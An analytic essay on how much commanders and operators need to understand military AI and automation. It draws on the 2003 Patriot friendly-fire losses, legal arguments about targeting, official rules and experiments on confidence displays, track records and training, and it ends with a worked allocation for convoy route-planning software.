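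Abstraction also has a risk, because whoever designs the summary has to guess which details will matter. In April 2003, a US pilot died after a battalion's tactical director gave an order without taking into account one missile battery's operating mode, which can seem like a detail that only the battery's crew needs to know.

### The loss of an F/A-18

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides its own missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Its software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but it divided work between people and machine in much the same way as planned for newer systems.

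On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Hawley, who had worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years, describes the response in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further launch, so units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then engage a target only after someone had returned a launcher to ready.

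Over a week later, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor searched for one with its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

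Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the path of a missile that didn't exist. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command's official conclusion instead emphasised that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

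If the operators misjudged a real track, seeing why the system classified it as it did might have helped them notice the mistake. But if interference created the track, the system applied its classification rules correctly to false data, and an explanation of those rules would have confirmed that the track looked like a missile.

| What the director might have known | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
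| The rules for classifying a track | Probably not, since the false track looked like a missile |
| That neighbouring radars can create false tracks | Perhaps, if he knew where the radars were and had time to ask |
| That the batteries were in automatic mode | Yes, if he remembered what this meant |
| That in automatic mode a ready launcher fires without another order | Yes, if he also knew the mode |

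The last row describes the system's internal logic, so the case doesn't show that knowledge of the algorithm is useless. Hawley says operators have to understand how the control algorithms determine what the system does. But the director needed to know only one rule of the firing logic. Hawley can't say whether the director never knew the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. If he forgot, a lecture on the software before the war would have done little good, while a line on his screen reading "automatic: ready launchers will fire" might have stopped him.

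Nobody could have warned him about the false tracks because the error had not been found, and Ding thinks it would have been difficult to discover during development. But testers had already found the error that led to the loss of the Tornado. They knew Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. The crew had about a minute to decide, so even a warning might not have saved the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues add that training consisted largely of rote drills and that crews had learned to trust the system without question.

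### Whether to use automatic mode at all

Senior officers had made a more important decision long before, which was to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley learned from an engineer that this mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army initially told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002 it was the default.

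A commander reviewing this choice needs to know where the mode came from, what conditions it suits, and what share of its alarms is likely to be real. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights a day pass within range and one in 1,000 produces a false missile track. The commander can expect one false alarm a day. If the enemy launches four missiles a day and the system detects them all, 80% of alarms are real. If the enemy runs low and launches one missile every four days, only 20% are real. Automatic fire may be sensible in the first case and reckless in the second, even though the software and its error rate are the same. A full description of the algorithm would not include how many missiles the enemy has left.

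The wartime record was too short to settle the matter. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft shot down in 11 engagements, a rate of 18% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, including one in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot unit whose radar had locked on to him.

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. It could do this without understanding the classification software, but the restriction more or less took Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

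### Whether the law requires an explanation

Some lawyers argue that commanders need explanations whether or not these improve decisions, because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, depends on commanders' judgement. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, applies this argument to three rules. Distinction requires attackers to separate military targets from civilians. Proportionality requires them to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to take all feasible measures to spare civilians, including verifying the target.

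On distinction, Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly make an honest determination from facts he doesn't know. This is partly convincing, but it covers both the facts behind a recommendation and the way the system weighed them. Suppose software flags a house because an enemy officer telephoned from it yesterday. The commander can check the intercepted call and ask whether the officer is still there, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

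The two are harder to separate if the software flags a man because his phone moves like those of thousands of known fighters. No short list of facts supports that conclusion. The commander needs independent evidence of what the man is doing, because a civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. A chart of the most influential features would not replace that evidence.

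On proportionality, Sullivan notes that military advantage changes with the course of the war, and he cites Germany's position that it can't be calculated in the abstract. If software does the weighing, the commander may not know how it traded civilian lives against advantage. The software could instead estimate only civilian harm and leave the weighing to the commander, who would still need to know the assumptions behind the estimate. A forecast of two deaths that assumes a night attack, when an office is empty, is worthless for an attack at noon. Sullivan's objection is strongest against a single ranking that combines harm and advantage, because the commander can't separate the two.

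On precaution, Sullivan says a commander can't easily verify a target without knowing what led the system to it. But fresh evidence from outside the system, such as a new drone image, is a better test than the system's explanation, which may repeat its error. Staff can still use the explanation to decide what to look for in the image.

The time commanders have to review each target may matter more than any of this. Sullivan reports that Israeli officials credited an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", with raising the number of targets that could be identified in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. A commander reviewing 100 targets a day without sleeping would have 14.4 minutes for each. Marijan (2025) notes in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, that Israel has released little information about how its systems work and denies that they select targets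 without human involvement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much checking takes place.

### Whether good test results are enough

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, addresses the dispute through ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He leaves open whether good test results could justify using a system that nobody can explain, but he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. On a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and other uses of force might require a high score.

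Boothby also argues that commanders may assume the systems issued to them are lawful, within the limits set by the state's legal review and its instructions for use. Testers and reviewers, who have more time and training, would then do most of the work of understanding the system. But a lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully. The legal review can't establish whether a particular house is a military target on a given day, so it doesn't answer Sullivan's point about individual attacks. The arrangement also fails if testers don't share their findings, as happened before the Tornado was lost.

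Boothby's main worry about testing is that a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Tests also support weaker claims than people may think. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). At 100 recommendations a day, that could mean an average of one mistake a day. The calculation also assumes that conditions in the war resemble those in the trials, and the enemy will try to make them different.

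Explanations could help testers discover, before anyone uses a system in a desert, that it recognises tanks by the mud around them. That is a good reason to demand explanations from suppliers, but it doesn't mean the commander should read them.

Boothby also considers the objection that people make mistakes and can't always be trusted either. He replies that we can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors, which may be impossible with an AI system. This is a fair point about learning, but if a tested system makes far fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces, insisting on the more explainable option could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths. Sullivan accepts that AI may generally distinguish targets more accurately than people, but doubts that this holds in harder cases. His argument therefore works only if the law values a commander's own judgement for some reason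 beyond accuracy, such as the ability to hold somebody responsible.

### What the rules ask for

Official rules require less than Sullivan would like. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, required that designs allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It also called for an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows them the system's status. An interface that showed the batteries' mode might have helped the director in the Patriot case. The directive doesn't directly cover software that only drafts plans.

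In November 2023 the United States and several other countries adopted a legally non-binding political declaration on military AI. It calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. As Sullivan points out, it doesn't mention explainability, so a state could satisfy it by keeping good records on a model whose individual outputs nobody can explain. NATO's first AI strategy did include explainability as a principle, under which systems should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". NATO kept the principle in its revised strategy but set no goals for achieving it.

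These rules don't specify who should understand what. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which is what a military's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. She finds governments much more willing to offer internal transparency, because disclosing details to outsiders could help an enemy poison the data or interfere with the system. She also asks whether a commander must understand how every node in an AI system is connected, and how much understanding would be enough to make them accountable.

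Vague requirements can have little effect. Patriot units operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined it, and that developers and users considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. A requirement for "appropriate" understanding could also have little effect unless it specifies what the person must be able to do, such as say which order would cause the system to fire.

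### Language models and plans

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that checking whether outputs were right works for software that identifies vehicles, but less well for language models that draft plans or predict what an enemy intends. Most arguments about reliability assume that someone can eventually make this check. But a plan's success or failure doesn't reliably show whether it was the best available, because luck also affects the outcome. There may therefore be no accuracy rate to give a commander who asks how often the model's plans are "correct".

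Armed forces are already moving in this direction. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control project combines data from formerly separate systems into a continuous picture of the battlefield, and Pfaff expects such systems to increasingly propose decisions as well. Balis and O'Neill report that a British armoured brigade completed parts of its planning ten times faster in a test of automated summaries and language processing, but they don't report whether the plans were better. Pfaff notes that speed is easier to measure than quality, so people may be tempted to judge these systems by speed.

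A chain of models also makes explanation harder. One might summarise reports, a second estimate the enemy's strength, and a third draft a plan. Boothby asks whether anyone could explain the combined result, even with an explanation of each part. As in the four-person briefing, caveats can also get lost along the way, since one that the first model drops won't reach the third.

Pfaff proposes that commanders judge "fit" instead of reliability, by asking whether people and software together represent the situation well, draw plausible conclusions from it, and revise those conclusions as events unfold. He is probably right that a commander should judge the whole headquarters and not just the model. But he gives no measure of fit and no threshold for when to stop using a system. Revising conclusions also depends on feedback, which senior commanders get late.

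He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This can't be true as a general rule. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and the staff catch 80% of its mistakes, 2% of its outputs are undetected mistakes. If a better system is wrong 2% of the time and the staff catch nothing, the figure is still 2%. The better system is more dangerous only if its remaining mistakes are more harmful, or if the staff have lost the skills they need when it fails. Both are possible in war, where an enemy may look for the errors nobody expects.

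The staff can test parts of a plan even when nobody can test the whole. They can send an engineer to inspect a bridge and check how much fuel is available. An assumption about the enemy's intentions is harder to check, but it usually implies something the staff can observe. If the plan assumes that the enemy will defend a town, the staff can decide in advance which movements would suggest a withdrawal, and tell the commander as soon as they see them.

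## What to show instead, and when

A commander who knows which enemy movements would contradict a plan can test it without knowing how a language model drafted it. Designers can also show other information that people can use without understanding AI, such as how confident the system is or how often it has been right in similar conditions. *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), a review of research on human–AI teams, suggests that such figures may be more useful than explanations from algorithms. Later experiments only partly support this.

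### Confidence in a single recommendation

A confidence display puts a number or phrase, such as "70%" or "somewhat confident", beside each recommendation. Operators can't check everything, and the display should help them see which recommendations most need checking.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a test with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, a student chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these phrases meant the advice was 90% or 60% likely to be right, and the figures were accurate.

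When the software was highly confident, the labels led students to accept more of its right advice, override less of its wrong advice and decide faster. These effects cancelled out, so students who saw the labels were no better overall at telling right advice from wrong than students who didn't. The labels also didn't improve overall speed, workload, trust or usability.

This may be because a confidence label doesn't change the best choice for someone who has no idea which vehicle is better. That person should accept advice that is right 90% of the time, and also advice that is right 60% of the time, because rejecting even the 60% advice would be right only 40% of the time. Confidence did change the best choice in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received automated advice about ice forming on their aircraft. The advice was right 89% of the time at high confidence and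 only 25% at low confidence. Pilots who saw the current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule on average but discarded the quarter that was right.

In less extreme cases, a confidence label can help if the person's own accuracy lies between the software's accuracy at its two confidence levels. Suppose an operator working alone is right 75% of the time. The software is highly confident in half the cases, where it is right 90% of the time, and somewhat confident in the rest, where it is right 60% of the time. The operator scores 75% whether he ignores the software or always accepts its advice. If he accepts only the highly confident advice and otherwise decides for himself, he scores (90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5%. This assumes that he does as well as usual on the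 cases where the software is less confident, which may be harder for him too.

Software can also apply such a rule itself, which Zerilli and colleagues call dynamic task allocation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calculates how well one such rule would have done in its second picture-puzzle experiment. The rule would have accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%. Students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves scored 60.5%, so they didn't make full use of them. The researchers made this calculation after the experiment, so the rule still needs a test on new puzzles.

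Students rated the probabilities as the clearest display for picture puzzles (4.42 out of 5, against 3.50 for written explanations). The order reversed for the law-school questions (3.74 for probabilities, 4.40 for the AI's explanations), where a probability doesn't help anyone find the flaw in an argument.

Other results are mixed. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from several ways of stating confidence when people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. But graded alarms, such as "potentially too high", improved performance in experiments where people had a second task. The 2024 paper suggests that people with less time to check may depend more on the label. If so, confidence displays would help a busy operator more than a student with one task, but would also do more harm when wrong.

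### When the stated confidence is wrong

The operator who is right 75% of the time alone accepts all advice marked "90%". If the enemy begins using decoys and this advice becomes right only 55% of the time, he will be right on only 55% of these cases, 20 points worse than if he had ignored the software. The label also discourages the check that might reveal the problem. Learned systems are prone to this overconfidence because a neural network can give a high probability for an input unlike anything in its training data.

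Evaluators can check whether a system is overconfident by grouping its past outputs by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If only 70 of the last 100 outputs marked "90%" were right, the operator should see 70%. This corrected figure is reliable only in conditions like those that produced the past outputs, so the screen should also show a warning when current conditions differ.

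Showing the reason for low confidence along with the figure can be more useful than showing the figure alone. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a review, recommends giving both so that people know when to scrutinise the output. An operator who sees "60%, no radar return for the past minute" knows where to look, as did people shown "dense fog" in the convoy experiment. I know of no experiment that separates the effect of the reason from that of the figure.

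### Track record by type of situation

A track record shows how often the system has been right in conditions like the current ones, based on results rather than the system's own estimate. Zerilli and colleagues prefer continuously updated feedback to a single cumulative score because it better shows users how the system is performing now.

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this by telling people how reliable the vehicle-planning software was before each block of missions. A display of the software's reasoning helped people reject more of its wrong advice when its reliability was low, but not when it was high, perhaps because they no longer examined the display closely. Telling people that a system is reliable can therefore make other safeguards, such as this display, less effective.

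*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a similar result from an experiment with a simulated drone swarm. Hussein and colleagues found that trust built mainly on reliability made people rely on the swarm more, while trust built on transparency led them to reject more of its mistakes. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, however, people who saw a fuller display of the software's reasoning accepted more of its right advice but did not reject more of its wrong advice. The software's mistakes were visible in that display. For example, a chart might be missing a rain symbol that it should have included. So people may use a good display mainly to confirm advice they were inclined to accept.

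The main practical difficulty with track records is small sample size. If three of a system's last 50 alarms were false, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%. Splitting the 50 alarms by weather and terrain makes each rate more relevant but less certain.

### Detail on demand

Designers can also keep most detail off the main screen and let operators open it on request, so they spend time on it only when they expect it to be useful. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared this approach with an explanation that people had to step through in a fixed order. In a simulation with several vehicles, people who could request what they wanted trusted the system more, and their performance and usability ratings were as good or better.

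This is a reasonable case for letting people choose which parts of an explanation to read. It is weaker evidence that they need an explanation at all, because it compares two ways of delivering one. The rise in trust is a benefit only if the system deserved more trust than people had been giving it.

Detail on demand doesn't help an operator who is satisfied with a wrong recommendation, because he has no reason to open the panel that would show the error. In the hiring-system experiment described earlier, people who could look up answers about training data missed problems they hadn't thought to ask about. The screen should therefore show likely signs of error, such as a failed sensor, automatically and keep only background information behind a button.

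A display can also adapt to the user. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an earlier system that showed a cue only when it detected overtrust or undertrust, and its designers found that this improved both trust and team performance. Occasional cues are also less work for people than constantly watching a confidence figure. But to detect overtrust, the system has to determine whether the person or the machine would do the task better, which is much easier in a laboratory than in a headquarters.

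Adapting the display to a person's role is easier than adapting it to their experience, because the army knows who is a mechanic but can't as easily judge how experienced they are. Research for the US intelligence community reports two studies in which letting people set the level of detail themselves improved performance and engagement. But people don't always prefer the display that helps them most. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group that made the best decisions gave its display the lowest usability rating. Custom displays also complicate a change of shift, because the new operator may not know what the previous one chose to hide.

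### Explaining before and after the decision

An operator who has seconds for each recommendation may have hours to spare before and after the mission. The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller calls explaining the automation during those hours "displaced transparency". He notes that organisations often introduce automation because people are too busy to do the work, and people that busy have little time to read about what the automation is doing. In space or under enemy jamming, the information may not reach them at all.

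Miller gives the example of a reconnaissance mission. The supervisor and whoever flies the mission agree in advance on an hour's flight to the search area and an hour's search. If the aircraft finds a target, it will watch the target for another hour; otherwise it will leave. Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor knows roughly where the aircraft is, why it is there and what it will do next, without receiving a message. The plan has already given him the information at all three levels of the SAT model. If he later hears only that the aircraft is "monitoring", he can infer that it found a target.

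Miller also draws on work by Kambhampati and colleagues, who see an explanation as a way to reconcile two different models of a task. On this view, people need an explanation only where their model differs from the machine's, so most of a complete account of the machine's reasoning, which these researchers call a "soliloquy", is unnecessary. Planning and debriefing give a team time to talk through such differences and resolve them.

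The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Miller cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, in which debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average (*d* = 0.67). A person in a debriefing can describe what he knew at the time and agree to act differently. A language model may give a false account of why it recommended a route, and the team's feedback won't change it unless somebody updates the software or its instructions.

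Slides published by the National Academies also treat training as a form of transparency that people receive before using automation. Of the 15 studies of transparent automation counted in the slides, 12 found that transparency reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found an increase. This is encouraging, though the apartment-price experiments are evidence to the contrary. The count covers transparency in general, so it doesn't show that information given in advance works as well as information on the screen. A direct test would give operators the same facts before the mission, during it, or both, and compare how many mistakes they catch.

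People forget explanations given in advance, as the Patriot director may have done, and software changes can make those explanations outdated. Training suits facts that stay the same, such as what each mode does and which conditions cause errors, but the screen still has to show what varies, including the current mode. Miller also warns that planning and debriefing can produce groupthink, or lead a team to accept an unsafe practice as normal.

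### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. Typically, they record their own answer, see the AI's and then make a final decision. If the two answers differ, they know to examine the case again.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three such designs in their meal experiment. Depending on the design, participants decided first and could then revise their answer, waited before the AI's suggestion appeared, or saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once, so people did better when the AI was wrong. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, so the operators who most need these designs may benefit least from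 them.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first didn't lengthen the task, but it might for people who would otherwise accept the advice at a glance.

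Cognitive forcing may reduce acceptance of right and wrong advice equally. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a ten-point fall in both acceptance rates would reduce accuracy by six points, whereas the earlier illustration showed a gain. This loss may be acceptable where following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

Cognitive forcing would be hard to fit into the 50-second cycle described earlier, because the operator would have to examine the source data before seeing the reason that shows him where to look. The method is better suited to rare, serious decisions, such as approving a target that won't move. Units could also use it on a random tenth of routine cases. This would keep operators in practice and show how accurate they are without the AI, which the unit needs to know to judge whether their overrides help.

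### Training and the danger of slight knowledge

Teaching people a little about AI may not stop them from relying on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most.

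Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. A lecture that leaves officers impressed by neural networks but unable to say when one fails could put them in the most vulnerable group. But the researchers only measured participants' knowledge and did not vary it. People who know a little about AI may also differ in age, work or enthusiasm for technology, so the result doesn't prove that a short course would make anyone more biased. The participants were also members of the public, with less at stake than an air-defence crew.

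The result is still a good reason to judge courses by whether graduates catch more mistakes, rather than whether they can define a neural network. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of them serving US officers, recommend that training cover the system's limits and people's own habits. They point out that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. They also recommend introducing AI gradually and monitoring the performance of operators as well as software, much as air forces already evaluate aircrew. These practitioners' recommendations are based largely on road safety and aviation, and the article doesn't test them on military AI.

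Practice with a system may teach more than a lecture because the trainee sees its results. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports first evidence from simulations that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with an agent. The practice also has to include failures. If software makes one mistake in 200 recommendations, a trainee who handles 100 recommendations has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.995¹⁰⁰). Instructors can add mistakes, provided they tell trainees that the real error rate is much lower. Otherwise trainees may learn to reject good advice.

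### Specialists who examine the system for the user

Evaluators can use the algorithm, the training data and the full logs because they have the training and time to understand them. They can look for weak points, as the researchers in the apartment experiments did with the model's weights. They can then turn what they find into instructions an operator can follow, such as "approved for paved roads, not tested in snow".

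An obvious objection is that commanders must then trust the people who tested the system, and a commander who can't judge a neural network may be equally unable to judge its testers. Christianson and colleagues describe how this kind of trust failed with the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing trusted its flight-control software too much, and the regulator trusted Boeing's certification. Two aircraft crashed within months of each other, the first killing all 189 people on board.

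The objection is correct, but people are better at checking institutions than at checking neural networks. A commander's staff can ask who paid the evaluators, whether they could refuse approval, which version they tested and in what conditions, and whether they have reported serious faults before. If the answers are bad, the commander has grounds to restrict the system without understanding any of its code. The answers won't show whether the evaluators missed something, and a second team will help only if it uses different tests. If two teams each find 70% of faults independently, together they find 91%, but if both use the same test data, the second may add almost nothing.

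Evaluators also have to pass their findings on, which didn't happen with Patriot. An approval should therefore list the known faults and lapse when the software changes.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that deployers can understand, covering the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions include details of the training data or how to explain outputs only where relevant. Article 11 requires fuller technical documentation for the authorities and the bodies that assess a system.

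This fits the evidence better than a general demand to disclose the algorithm, but it is hard to establish whether deployers understand the instructions. The experiment on developers' explanations suggested that a correct explanation may still be useless to its readers. Regulators could ask developers to show that typical users can answer questions about a system's limits after reading its instructions.

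Article 13 doesn't yet apply. Its requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army that wants the same protection would have to write it into its contracts.

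### An allocation for route-planning software

Suppose an army buys software that recommends routes for supply convoys. A neural network estimates the chance that a convoy will arrive on time by each route, and the software recommends the route with the highest chance. A transport officer, the operator, accepts or rejects each recommendation. The commander decides when the unit may use the software, and a technical evaluator outside the unit tests it. The table shows what each of the three might see.

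| Person | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Practice on old trips, some with planted mistakes, and rules for when to check | Route, chance of arriving on time, main reason, its source and the record in these conditions | What happened on each trip, with a debriefing on surprises |
| Commander | Approved conditions, accuracy in each, known faults and who can suspend use | Warnings that conditions have left the approved range, and whether staff have checked important routes | Results by condition, and a choice to continue, restrict or withdraw |
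| Technical evaluator | Model, code, training data and test results | Automatic logs, without a part in individual decisions | Logs of failures and overrides, and a comparison of stated confidence with results |

On a wet morning, the operator sees a northern route with a 90% chance of arriving on time. The reason shown is that a bridge is open, according to an engineers' report from the previous afternoon. Below that, he sees that after heavy rain, convoys with similar forecasts arrived on time on only 14 of 20 trips. He was trained to call the engineers if their report is older than the rain, so the report time is useful to him because he knows what to do with it, unlike the participants in the RoboLeader experiment. The call takes two minutes and the convoy leaves in an hour, so he has time to make it.

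The commander needs to know that the software may be overconfident after rain. If the true chance were 90%, a record of 14 or fewer out of 20 would occur about 1% of the time. That is suspicious, but if staff check ten kinds of conditions, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one will look this bad by luck. The commander can require the call to the engineers on every wet day while the evaluator investigates. This precaution has little downside, and the commander can approve it without an explanation of the network.

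The evaluator finds that only 180 of the 9,000 trips in the training data followed heavy rain, so too little wet-weather data is a likely cause. The evaluator can test this by adding more such trips, retraining the network and comparing the old and new versions' forecasts on trips not used in training. If the new version does better, the evaluator updates the approved conditions and the operator's rules before the unit receives it. If it doesn't, the commander can keep the restriction or withdraw the software in wet weather.

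The evaluator also has to correct for a bias in the track record, because nobody finds out whether a convoy would have arrived on time by a route the operator rejected. Suppose the software recommends 100 routes, 80 of which would get a convoy there on time. The operator rejects five of those 80 and ten of the other 20. Of the 85 convoys that follow the software's advice, 75 arrive on time, or 88%. A commander who mistook this for the software's own accuracy might drop the operator's checks as unnecessary, and on-time arrivals would then fall to 80%.
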